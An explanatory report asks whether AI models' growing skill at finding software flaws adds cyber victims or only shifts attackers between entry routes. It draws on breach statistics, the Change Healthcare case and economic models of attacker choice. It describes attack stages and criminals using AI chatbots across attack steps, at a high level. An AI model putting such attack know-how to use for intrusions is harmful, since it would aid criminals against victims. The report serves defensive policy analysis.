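# Do gains in AI hacking ability raise real cyber harm, or change how attackers get in?

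## What does the question mean, and how does a cyberattack work?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems, usually for money and sometimes for intelligence or political effect. Some attacks rely on a flaw, which is a software mistake that lets outsiders do things the owner never meant to allow, and an exploit, which is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. Finding flaws and writing exploits used to be slow work for a small number of specialists. During 2026, AI systems became much better at both, and the cost fell sharply. That doesn't necessarily mean victims lose more, because attackers without an exploit have many other ways in, and those who switch methods may hit the same victims they would have hit anyway.

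Public figures for the web browser Firefox show how quickly AI models got better at finding software flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) collects these figures. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, later credited Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, with finding 271 bugs in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. All of these findings went to people who could fix them, but an attacker with a similar tool could search the same code.

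Fraud accounted for about 85% of the $20.9 billion in online losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Investment scams took $8.6 billion, and business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account to redirect a payment, took $3.0 billion. These schemes work by persuading somebody to send money, so a new exploit adds little to them. Reported ransomware losses came to only $32 million, but the FBI calls that figure artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, staff time and the cost of repairs.

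Attackers can use AI to break into machines without a new exploit. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, describes a case from February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack. The attacker got into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, and the devices had weak passwords and did not ask for a second proof of identity at login.

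### The steps of an attack

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre divides an attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Splitting the last stage makes it easier to see how attackers make money. An attack then runs from choosing a target to getting in, moving through the network, taking or locking data, and making money from it. An attack path is a complete route of this kind, from first entry to payoff.

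The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare followed almost all of this path. The company belongs to UnitedHealth Group and passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. *Examining the Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (Witty, 2024), the testimony to Congress of UnitedHealth's chief executive, describes the sequence. On 12 February, criminals used compromised login details to enter a portal that staff used to reach their desktops remotely and that did not require a second proof of identity. They moved through the company's systems and copied data out. Nine days after the login, they launched ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files to make them unusable. UnitedHealth cut its connections to Change's data centres to contain the damage, and Witty decided to pay the ransom.

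The criminals didn't need an exploit to get in. One might have helped them once inside, since an intruder with an ordinary account can sometimes use a software flaw to gain an administrator's powers, but Witty said only that they then moved "in more sophisticated ways". Attackers can also gain those powers without a flaw in the code. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes the 2025 investigations by Google's Mandiant unit, describes ransomware groups that created administrator accounts by abusing badly configured login systems. The same groups deleted backups, so victims had to pay or rebuild from nothing.

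An exploit does not help with the remaining steps of an attack, such as finding a company that can afford a ransom, negotiating the payment or moving the proceeds. AI may help with any of them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that their users had applied its models to all 14 categories of attacker activity in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, from reconnaissance to final damage. The accounts were a selection with unusually detailed records, so they show the range of uses better than the frequency of each. "AI makes attackers more capable" and "AI makes exploits cheaper" are different claims, but people often cite evidence for one to support the other.

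### The ways in

Breach statistics usually sort attacks by the initial access vector, the method the attacker first used to get into the victim's systems. Seven methods account for most of what investigators describe. Two of them exploit flaws, either known ones or zero-days. A known flaw is public and normally has a fix from the vendor, though many owners have not installed it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before any fix exists. The examples below come from Witty's testimony, Mandiant's cases, the NCSC's guidance in *Common cyber attacks* (2016), and *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by Cisco Talos, another firm that victims call in after a break-in.

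| Way in | Example | Does it need an exploit? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | Criminals log in to Change Healthcare's remote-access portal | No | Witty |
| Known flaws | An attacker scans the internet for machines that lack a published fix | Yes, often one that is already public | NCSC |
| Zero-days | A group that Mandiant labels UNC6201 attacks a Dell data-recovery product | Yes, a new one | Kutscher |
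| Phishing email | Deceptive emails, prepared with the help of an AI tool, reach public bodies in early 2026 | Usually not | Cisco Talos |
| Phone impersonation | Callers deceive a company's IT help desk to get past its login checks | No | Kutscher |
| Access from other criminals | One group gains a foothold through malicious adverts and hands it to a ransomware group | Depends on how the first group got in | Kutscher |
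| Compromised suppliers | Thieves take access keys from an online software vendor and enter its customers' systems | Depends on how they reached the supplier | Kutscher |

The rows overlap because some record where attackers got their access, such as from other criminals or through a supplier's stolen keys, but not how that access was first gained. This matters more than it used to because criminals now pass access on so quickly. In 2022 the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second group was more than eight hours. In 2025, Kutscher reports, it was 22 seconds, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the original infection. Earlier break-ins by another group were the most common way in for attackers in the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, at 30%. Some unknown part of that 30% must have begun with an exploit, and some with a careless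 click.

Exploits are nonetheless a major way for attackers to get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, ranks them first among initial access vectors, at 31% of breaches. Cheaper exploits therefore improve a method that criminals already use heavily, alongside several others that also work.

### From a flaw to a loss

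Headlines about AI and hacking tend to count flaws, but a flaw is different from a working exploit, a successful break-in or a loss. A flaw can sit in a program for decades without anybody using it. A working exploit uses the flaw to let an attacker do something useful to them, such as run their own commands. A break-in happens when somebody gets past a real victim's defences, with or without an exploit. A loss is what the victim then suffers, such as a ransom, a week without computers or customers' records put up for sale.

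Much can go wrong between a flaw and a working exploit. Pesoli and colleagues point out that an input which crashes a program need not give an attacker any control over it, and that an exploit which works on a test machine may fail against a hardened target. Attackers often have to join several flaws into a chain. The paper also separates a model's suspicion that a flaw exists from a flaw that the software's maintainers have confirmed, and gives a simple formula for the cost of one finding with proven impact:

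cost per finding = (C_G + C_V + C_I) / (N × p × q)

C_G is the cost of generating suspicions, C_V the cost of checking them and C_I the cost of proving that the confirmed ones can do damage. N is the number of suspicions, p the fraction that are genuine and q the fraction of genuine flaws that an attacker could exploit. In an invented example, half of 1,000 suspicions are genuine and a fifth of those are exploitable, leaving 100 exploitable flaws. If generating costs $10,000, checking $50,000 and proving $40,000, each exploitable flaw costs $1,000 to find. If generating were free, each would still cost $900. The formula describes defenders' work, but an attacker who wants a usable flaw has to do the same work. AI also makes checking and proving cheaper, so the real saving is larger than in this example, by an amount that depends on the stage at which the models help most.

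Attackers use an even smaller share of the flaws that are found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos Preview with selected organisations. By July 2026 those findings had led to 126 published CVEs (public identifiers for disclosed flaws), and VulnCheck could confirm real attacks on one of them. Of the 1,061 flaws Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general.

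These counts are early. Glasswing began only in April, and the median gap between a flaw's publication and the first confirmed attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, so some of the 126 may still be added to the list. The count also excludes flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret. Still, it shows that thousands of findings don't necessarily lead to thousands of attacks.

Losses also don't necessarily track the number of break-ins. Witty told Congress that UnitedHealth repelled more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. One that got through at Change Healthcare left pharmacists submitting claims by hand and rural practices struggling to make payroll. Within about two months, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans to keep providers afloat. Providers must repay the loans, so that sum measures the disruption rather than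 the final loss, but no count of intrusions would have predicted it. Realised harm, meaning the losses victims suffer, can therefore move quite differently from the number of flaws, exploits or break-ins.

### Who attacks

Fraudsters want a payment and seldom need to control a computer network. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of 2025's reported losses to cryptocurrency investment scams. Criminal enterprises based in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. A scammer meets the victim through a text message or a dating app, builds trust over weeks of plausible conversation, and shows fake profits on a fake trading site.

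Ransomware groups need to get inside a victim's network, but they can buy that access from someone else. They care about speed and about doing damage the victim cannot undo. They want an entry method that works often enough against companies able to pay.

States and their intelligence services mostly want to gather information without being noticed. In Mandiant's investigations, espionage intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases. Kutscher describes such groups working from routers and other network equipment, which security software rarely watches, and using zero-days, flaws the vendor has not yet fixed. Zero-days suit this work because there may be no easier way to get into a particular ministry unnoticed. But according to older NCSC guidance, attackers of every skill level often turn first to off-the-shelf tools, and a spy who can log in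 with a stolen password has no reason to use a zero-day.

Other attackers include political activists, disgruntled employees and people who hack for amusement. They matter here mainly because AI might make some of them more serious threats.

### Four possible results

Even if exploits become much cheaper, actual harm may not change, because attackers may already have had enough ways in, or defenders may use the same AI tools to fix flaws before anyone attacks them. Garrity interprets his figures the second way, arguing that for now frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do.

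Another possibility is substitution, in which attackers switch from one path to another because the other has become relatively easier. Pesoli and colleagues say this is why easier bug finding does not translate directly into greater attacker capability. Phishing is a likely example that doesn't involve AI. Email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions in Mandiant's data in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to 11%. Kutscher attributes this to attackers moving to the telephone after automated email filters improved. That is plausible, but the percentages alone can't prove it, because a method's share also falls when other methods grow.

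Expansion means attacks that would not have happened if hacking had not become easier. The clearest possible example from 2026 is a series of attacks on at least nine major South Korean banks, which exposed the financial data of tens of thousands of people. The security firm CrowdStrike traced them to a 26-year-old amateur in southern China who worked with several AI chatbots, according to a Washington Post story in Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026). If this account is right, he probably had no other method of attack to switch from. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation with experts, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, partly because it lowers the barriers to sophisticated exploitation.

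A jump in capability could also make a rare, very large attack more likely while the usual number of attacks stays about the same. Such an attack could come through a zero-day in software that thousands of organisations share, or through a failure at one company that many others depend on. The attack on Change Healthcare showed that a stolen password is sometimes enough to cause such a failure.

Several of these can be true at once. Ransomware groups might switch from bought passwords to exploits and attack the same hospitals as before, while amateurs attack banks that nobody would otherwise have attacked and investment scammers keep sending text messages. The share of break-ins that begin with an exploit would rise in that case, but it would also rise if attackers only switched methods and there were no additional victims.

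## When does a cheaper exploit add harm, and when does it replace another attack?

Whether cheaper exploits add victims depends on what the attackers would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers have modeled how attackers choose a way in and have tested some of the models against records of real attacks. The models differ mainly on whether an attacker who could break into a system will do so.

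### The weakest link

Security engineers often compare a system to a chain that breaks at its weakest link, because an attacker needs only one way in and will take the easiest. If several paths lead to the same payoff at costs c₁, c₂, … cₙ, the attacker takes the path with the lowest cost, provided the payoff is larger than that cost.

Suppose a criminal can enter a firm with a stolen password for $2,000 or with a new exploit for $50,000. If AI cuts the price of the exploit to $10,000, the criminal still uses the password. If the price falls to $1,000, the criminal switches and saves $1,000, but the firm suffers one break-in either way. A cheaper exploit adds a victim only when the criminal had no other affordable way into the firm.

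In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian distinguished systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort from systems whose reliability depends on the least careful person. A company's login system is close to the second kind, because one employee's reused password can let an intruder in.

Weakest-link reasoning is a good reason to expect substitution. But it depends on the attacker having already picked the firm and being unwilling to give up, and it leaves out the firm's response.

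### Defenders who wait and see

Böhme and Moore (2010) added the defender's response in a model they call the iterated weakest link. A defender protects one asset against a list of threats, each with its own defence. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The parameter σ sets how much the true costs differ from those estimates.

The game runs in rounds. The defender decides which threats to block, and the attacker, who knows the true costs, uses the cheapest one left open if it is profitable. After an attack, the defender knows which open threat was cheapest and can block it before the next round.

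In their worked case the asset is worth $1 million, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and there are 25 threats. The cheapest attack has an expected cost of $15,000, and the costs rise in steps of $1,000. A defender who knows the costs exactly needs eleven defences, because the cheapest threat still open then costs $26,000, more than the $25,000 at stake. Uncertainty changes this a good deal:

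| Uncertainty about attack costs (σ) | Defences, if the defender must buy them all at the start | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At σ = 1, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences and suffers more attacks than one who must buy everything at once, but earns a return on security spending of 52.8% instead of 31.2%, because some attacks are worth accepting to learn where to spend. At σ = 4, a defender who must buy everything at once knows so little about where the attack will come from that the best choice is to buy nothing.

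Suppose the fifteenth threat on the list, which costs $29,000, is an exploit, and AI cuts its cost to $14,000. An attacker would have hit a firm with no defences anyway, by the $15,000 route, so only the method changes. A firm with eleven defences was safe and now suffers an attack. In this model, then, cheaper exploits add the most harm for firms that have closed the other ways in.

The harm may not last, since the defender can block the exploit in the next round. But a sudden fall in the cost of exploits makes defenders' old estimates unreliable, and in the table more uncertainty means more attacks even when the defender responds sensibly. In Böhme and Moore's example, after chip cards arrived in Britain, fraudsters moved to unprotected kinds of transaction faster than the banks expected. Their model has only one attacker and one asset, though, while a real criminal can leave a well-protected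 firm and rob another.

### Why most people escape attack

Most people neglect basic precautions online, and most of them come to no harm, which doesn't fit weakest-link reasoning. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, proposes an explanation. An attacker who targets millions of people has to make a profit on average, and a trick that works on one victim may lose money across all of them. An attacker may get into the occasional bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. In Varian's terms, a mass attacker faces the sum of everybody's effort, not the weakest link.

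Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, wrote this as a condition that any attack for money must meet:

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting the attacks that fail, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Suppose an exploit earns $30,000 when it works but works only once in 20 attempts. The average gain is $1,500, so attempts that cost $2,000 lose $500 each on average.

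Herley calculated that with two billion internet users and even two million attackers, there would be 1,000 users per attacker, so a determined attacker can't be working on everybody. Scalable attacks, such as spam and self-spreading malware, get around this limit because doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Attacks that need effort for each target are not scalable, and Herley thinks most types of attack fall into this group.

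Attackers who can't hit everybody have to guess who is worth attacking, and even an exploit that works perfectly doesn't help them guess. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Herley compares this with screening mammograms, which after decades of refinement flag patients with cancer only about 14.5 times as often as healthy ones.

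Attackers also have to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen funds and send them on by a method the bank can't undo. A mule can be used only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. He cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million.

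This part of the argument is weaker now. Herley mentioned ransomware in one sentence, saying that it works best against people who don't keep backups. Ransomware groups now delete the backups, and the victim pays them directly, so they don't need a money mule to empty a bank account. Turning access into money is probably much less of an obstacle in attacks on companies than it was in attacks on consumers in 2010, though the groups still need people to negotiate with victims and launder the proceeds.

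### Old exploits that still work

Herley's condition covers a whole attack. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) addresses the narrower question of when an attacker who already has a working exploit will pay for another. It starts from the fact that writing an exploit is expensive while continuing to use one costs almost nothing. Its attackers are work-averse in the sense that they will not build or buy a new exploit while the old one still brings in enough.

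The number of machines open to an exploit shrinks as owners install fixes. At some point the remaining victims are too few, and the attacker pays for a new exploit. The best time to do so, counted from the launch of the old one, is

T* = (1/δ) × log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ′ − θ) × N ]

C is the cost of developing the new exploit, and r is the revenue from each compromised machine, so C/r is the number of machines the attacker must compromise to recover that cost. N is the number of machines in the population. The attacker's existing exploits work on a share θ of them, and adding the new exploit raises that share to θ′. Owners install fixes at rate λ, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, the rate at which revenue loses value to the attacker the later it arrives.

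The attacker waits longer when the new exploit costs more, and less when it reaches more machines that the attacker couldn't reach before. An exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no additional machines (θ′ = θ), so the attacker has little reason to build it while the old one works. The formula holds only when the expression in square brackets is at least 1. If C falls far enough, the expression drops below 1 and the attacker no longer has a reason to wait. At a cost of zero, the attacker can use any flaw at any time, as traditional security advice assumes.

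Allodi and colleagues used the model to predict that mass attackers would use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and take a long time to adopt new exploits. They tested these predictions with records from Symantec, a large antivirus vendor, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. The data contained 1,573 distinct attack signatures. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are about 2.3 million observations, each pairing an earlier attack with a later one on similar machines.

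The results mostly agree with the predictions. In all four categories of software, the most common pair of attacks was two on the same flaw. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploits. After around 800 days, a later attack was as likely to target a different flaw as the original flaw. For server software, the data do not distinguish attacks on new versions from attacks on a second flaw in the same version.

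Internet Explorer seemed to contradict the model because of a single pair of flaws in version 7, both of which attackers had used. The published exploit for one was the other's code rearranged, with new variable names, so the second exploit had taken almost no work to write. AI may now be making exploits in general easier to write, and this is the closest example in the data. In this one case, attackers did use the additional exploit.

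The regression results also fit. In the version with the most controls, the number of attacked machines was about 27% to 37% lower, depending on the estimation method, where the later flaw was easy to exploit. In the model, this happens because a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to repay its cost. If so, AI should lead attackers to adopt exploits sooner and use them against smaller groups of machines. The 2026 paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* makes the same argument about little-used software, which attackers have tended to ignore because an exploit costs about the same to write whether a program has a thousand users or a billion.

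But the simplest regression explained only about 13% of the variation in attacked machines, even with every control included, and the data are from 2013 and earlier. Symantec's sensors recorded attempted attacks, not break-ins or losses. Allodi and colleagues also suggest that the pattern might arise because only a handful of people could write reliable exploits, or because attackers had trouble finding and dealing with suppliers. They doubt the first explanation because several sellers were competing in the criminal markets they knew of. AI would loosen either limit, but by adding skilled labour rather than by making a lazy attacker's choice cheaper.

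The model also covers only mass attackers. Allodi and Massacci's *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, an earlier version of the same research, treats "dedicated" attackers, who want to get into one particular organisation, as a separate group. These attackers launch few attacks, and there is little data for testing a model of them.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures for a market of 1,000 firms. Criminals earn $30,000 from each victim after allowing for failed attempts and every cost except entry. Entry costs $2,000 with a stolen password, $4,000 through a known flaw and $50,000 through a new flaw. Each firm suffers at most one attack a year.

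Criminals can use passwords to enter 600 of the firms, and 300 of these also have known flaws. They can enter another 150 firms only through known flaws, and the last 250 only through new ones.

At these prices, criminals attack the 600 firms by password and the 150 through known flaws. They leave the other 250 alone because an attack would cost $50,000 and earn only $30,000. Of the 750 attacks, 20% begin with an exploit. The table shows what happens when the cost of an exploit falls.

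| Entry costs | By password | By known flaw | By new flaw | Total attacks | Share using an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting costs | 600 | 150 | 0 | 750 | 20% |
| Known flaw falls to $1,000 | 300 | 450 | 0 | 750 | 60% |
| New flaw falls to $35,000 | 600 | 150 | 0 | 750 | 20% |
| New flaw falls to $20,000 | 600 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Known flaw falls to $1,000 and new flaw to $20,000 | 300 | 450 | 250 | 1,000 | 70% |

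When known flaws become cheaper than passwords, criminals switch methods at the 300 firms that are open to both. The share of attacks that use an exploit triples, but the number of victims stays the same. When the price of new flaws falls to $20,000, there are 250 more victims, but the exploit share only doubles. An analyst who tracked only that share would misjudge which change did more harm.

The size of the price cut is also a poor guide to its effect. Cutting an exploit's price from $50,000 to $35,000 changes nothing, while cutting it from $4,000 to $1,000 changes how criminals attack 300 firms, because the exploit becomes cheaper than passwords. A cut from $4,000 to $3,000 would not have done that, so the pattern of attacks would have stayed the same.

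Now suppose that the criminals have enough negotiators and money launderers for only 400 victims a year. At the starting costs, they choose 400 of the firms with weak passwords, because those are the most profitable. If the cost of known flaws falls to $1,000, they instead choose 400 of the 450 firms with known flaws. The share of attacks that use exploits rises from zero to 100%. There are still 400 victims, but at least 100 of them have no password weakness and would previously have been safe. If instead the cost of new flaws falls to $20,000, nothing changes, because there are already more cheap targets than the criminals can handle.

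### The diversion ratio

Economists who study company mergers use a measure called the diversion ratio to describe how customers move between products. It works for attacks as well. Here it means the share of extra attacks on one path that would otherwise have happened on another path:

D = (fall in attacks on other paths) / (rise in attacks on the cheaper path)

The number of additional attacks is then the increase in attacks on the cheaper path times (1 − D). In the example, cheaper exploits for known flaws lead to 300 more exploit attacks and 300 fewer password attacks, so D = 1 and no attacks are additional. Cheaper exploits for new flaws lead to 250 more exploit attacks and don't reduce attacks on the other paths, so D = 0 and all 250 are additional. If both kinds of exploit get cheaper, exploit attacks rise by 550 and password attacks fall by 300, so D is about 0.55.

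The ratio depends on the starting price of an exploit. Suppose known flaws had cost $40,000 to use at first, too much to be worthwhile. The 150 firms open only through known flaws would have been safe. A fall to $1,000 would bring 450 exploit attacks, 300 of which would otherwise have been password attacks, so D would be two-thirds instead of 1. A ratio measured when attackers already used known flaws heavily may therefore be a bad guide to new flaws, which most criminals have never been able to afford.

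Losses can change even when the ratio is 1. If a firm lost an average of $200,000 from a password break-in and $250,000 from one that used an exploit (both figures are invented), the 300 attacks that switched would add $15 million in losses without adding any victims.

### Overlap, profit, capacity and newcomers

In the example, substitution happens because 300 firms are open to both passwords and known flaws. British survey figures suggest that this overlap is large in practice. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government finding that 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and that 40% asked for a second proof of identity at login. If the two precautions were unrelated, about 41% of businesses would have neither. The real figure is probably higher, since a firm that neglects one is likely to neglect the other.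 Firms without these policies aren't necessarily open to attack, but the figures suggest that many firms with unpatched flaws are also easy to enter by password, so a cheaper exploit mostly gives attackers another way into them.

Where the paths don't overlap, added harm depends on whether the attack is profitable. The example has a single threshold of $30,000 because every victim in it is worth the same. Real firms vary, so each fall in cost makes more of them worth attacking, and attacks are likely to expand gradually.

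Murphy and Stone think that group is very large. They call poorly defended firms "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that many have escaped attack so far because they weren't worth a skilled person's time. In their view, vulnerable firms have always outnumbered trained attackers, and AI that can do a trained attacker's work removes that limit on attacks. They take the Conti ransomware group's advertisements for jobs requiring substantial skills as a sign that more staff would have meant more attacks.

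Herley agrees with Murphy and Stone that most vulnerable firms escape because nobody targets them. They disagree about what attackers lack. If attackers lack a cheap way to find victims and get paid, cheaper exploits change little, whereas if they lack skilled labour in general, AI could cause many more attacks. But the labour argument applies to AI that can do most of an attack, from choosing the target to moving through the network. An AI tool that only writes exploits saves attackers only the time they used to spend on exploits, so it saves nothing for criminals who enter with passwords.

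Defences inside the network are a further limit. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through n layers of defence, each of which fails with probability p:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With ten weak layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. Five more such layers would keep the chance at 0.1% against roughly 340 attempts. A modest improvement in defence can therefore offset a very large increase in attacks.

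The result is weaker if attackers learn from their failures, because each layer they defeat then stays defeated. Protection then depends on how soon the defender notices them. In Lohn's example, attackers face 15 defences that each take 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at every attempt. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds is below 5%. The calculations assume that the layers fail independently. A flaw in a login system or firewall that several layers rely on could open them all at once, which is a good reason to worry more about exploits for those shared systems. Firms with few layers, such as Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations, get little of this protection in any case.

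Newcomers are the clearest source of additional attacks, because they were not already attacking by another method. For this reason, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines the rise in attack volume as the change in attempts per attacker multiplied by the change in the number of attackers. But some newcomers will attack firms that an established group would have hit anyway. If the first attack leaves a firm with nothing left to extort, the newcomer's attack replaces the established group's.

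*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a paper on the security of future mobile networks, presents a formal model in which an attacker is active only if the payoff from existing routes exceeds a fixed development cost plus the expected loss from being identified. Better defences reduce that payoff and drive some attackers out. For a highly capable attacker who remains, they also make a newly discovered route more valuable relative to existing ones, so AI that lowers the cost of discovery matters most to that attacker. Similarly, if every firm in the 1,000-firm example fixes its passwords and known flaws, no attacks remain when a new flaw costs $50,000, but a fall to $20,000 could bring attacks on every firm that has a new flaw to find.

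### Do attackers really choose this way?

All of these models assume that attackers have some idea of what each path costs and choose accordingly. The best direct evidence that they do comes from a closed Russian criminal marketplace. For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) spent more than six months building an identity in affiliated forums to get in, then recorded the prices of 38 exploit packages. He used Symantec's data to check which of the flaws they targeted had been exploited on a large scale. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds of large-scale use halved.

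So price matters to criminals, at least in this market. But the sample is small, and expensive exploits tended to be newer, which may also have affected their use. The finding also concerns only individual exploits. It suggests that a cheaper exploit gets more use, but we can't tell from it whether the exploit's users would otherwise have attacked the same victims with something else, so the diversion ratio could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

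One objection is that attackers follow habit, and Allodi's data do show slow change. Half of the exploits in kits, which are rented bundles of ready-made attacks, were more than nine months old when they first appeared on the market, and the typical exploit stayed about six months before a new one for the same vendor's software arrived. Work aversion explains some of this, since attackers sensibly avoid unnecessary effort, but personality seems to play a part as well. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) found that attackers' reasoning style and appetite for risk predicted which techniques they used. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did less scanning and exploitation, and spent more effort moving through networks they had already entered. Habits like these delay both the replacement of old attacks and the addition of new ones, so attackers may not react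 to cheaper exploits for months or years.

A stronger objection is that attackers differ in skill. In the 1,000-firm example, every criminal can use every path, but someone who has only ever bought stolen passwords may not know how to use an exploit, however cheap it is. That person also needs time to learn. If AI removes that need, the people who gain most are those who couldn't use exploits before. Some are existing criminals who will switch methods, and others are newcomers who will add attacks. The proportion of each matters more than the average fall in cost, and it can't be worked out from any of the models.

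Ransomware groups often buy access from specialist brokers, as *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) describes. A broker who knows only phishing won't switch to exploits, but a ransomware group can easily switch by buying from a different broker. One kind of attack can therefore replace another across the market even if no broker changes methods.

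Cheaper exploits may not fully replace phishing, however. A phishing broker who loses customers to them may cut prices instead of quitting, leaving operators with more access on offer in total. In the example, an operator pays $2,000 for password access and gains $30,000, so even free access would raise profit by only about 7%. The extra access would lead to more victims only if operators had been short of access. If they were already turning it down because they lacked staff, most of the extra would go unsold.

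Profit models fit least well for attackers who don't want money, such as an intelligence service with a budget and a list of targets. If the price of an exploit falls from $50,000 to $20,000, a service with $1 million to spend can buy 50 instead of 20, and it will probably use all 50 even if none would make a criminal a profit. How much harm the extra 30 do depends on whether the service uses them against organisations it couldn't already enter with a password.

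## What happened when the cost of an attack changed before?

Figures from past sudden changes in the cost of an attack allow rough estimates of the diversion ratio. In the two best-documented cases, a defence made one path harder, so the ratio here is the rise in attacks on other paths divided by the fall in attacks on that path. A ratio of 1 means the defence only moved attacks to other paths.

### Chip cards in Britain

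Until the mid-2000s, British shoppers signed for card payments, and criminals could copy a card's magnetic stripe. Fraud on UK cards cost £504 million in 2004, including £129.7 million from counterfeit cards and £114.4 million from lost and stolen ones, according to industry figures reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The banks then moved to "chip and PIN", which combines a hard-to-copy chip with a secret number. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the cost of the change at £1–2 billion.

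Chip and PIN cut losses on face-to-face purchases in British shops from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But cards kept their magnetic stripes, so criminals copied the stripes in Britain and used the copies in countries without chip terminals. Fraud abroad rose by £90.5 million in 2007, to £207.6 million, according to Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*. Online and telephone purchases, which the industry calls "card-not-present", needed neither the chip nor the PIN. The figures for 2006 to 2010 come from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*, and those for 2025 from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

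| Year | Counterfeit cards | Card-not-present |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m |
| 2007 | £144.3m | £290.5m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2009 | £80.9m | £266.4m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

Total card losses reached £609.9 million in 2008, about £106 million more than in 2004, but card spending grew faster. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) gives losses as 0.14% of card spending in 2004 and 0.12% in 2008. At the 2004 rate, losses in 2008 would have been about £710 million, roughly £100 million more than they were. Without adjusting for spending, the diversion ratio would appear to be above 1, as if chip and PIN had made fraud worse.

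The second comparison is probably fairer, because opportunities for online fraud were growing anyway. Card-not-present losses rose 243% between 2001 and 2008, while the value of online shopping rose 524%. Some of the fraud that people blamed on displacement from shops would have happened even without chip cards.

Counterfeit fraud fell by more than two-thirds in the two years after 2008. The industry credits the spread of chip terminals abroad, which closed the route that criminals had moved to. Card-not-present fraud also fell after banks began asking online shoppers for a password. But Light Blue Touchpaper points out that some banks changed their terms at the same time to make customers liable for purchases approved with the password. The industry's figures leave out losses that banks refuse to refund, so part of the fall may come from losses that customers bore themselves.

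By 2025 card fraud losses were £594.9 million, close to the 2008 figure in cash terms but only about 0.057% of spending. Criminals were getting around one-time passcodes by persuading cardholders to read them out. The passcodes cut the average loss per online or telephone fraud from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but criminals made up for it by increasing the number of cases from 1.4 million to 3.2 million.

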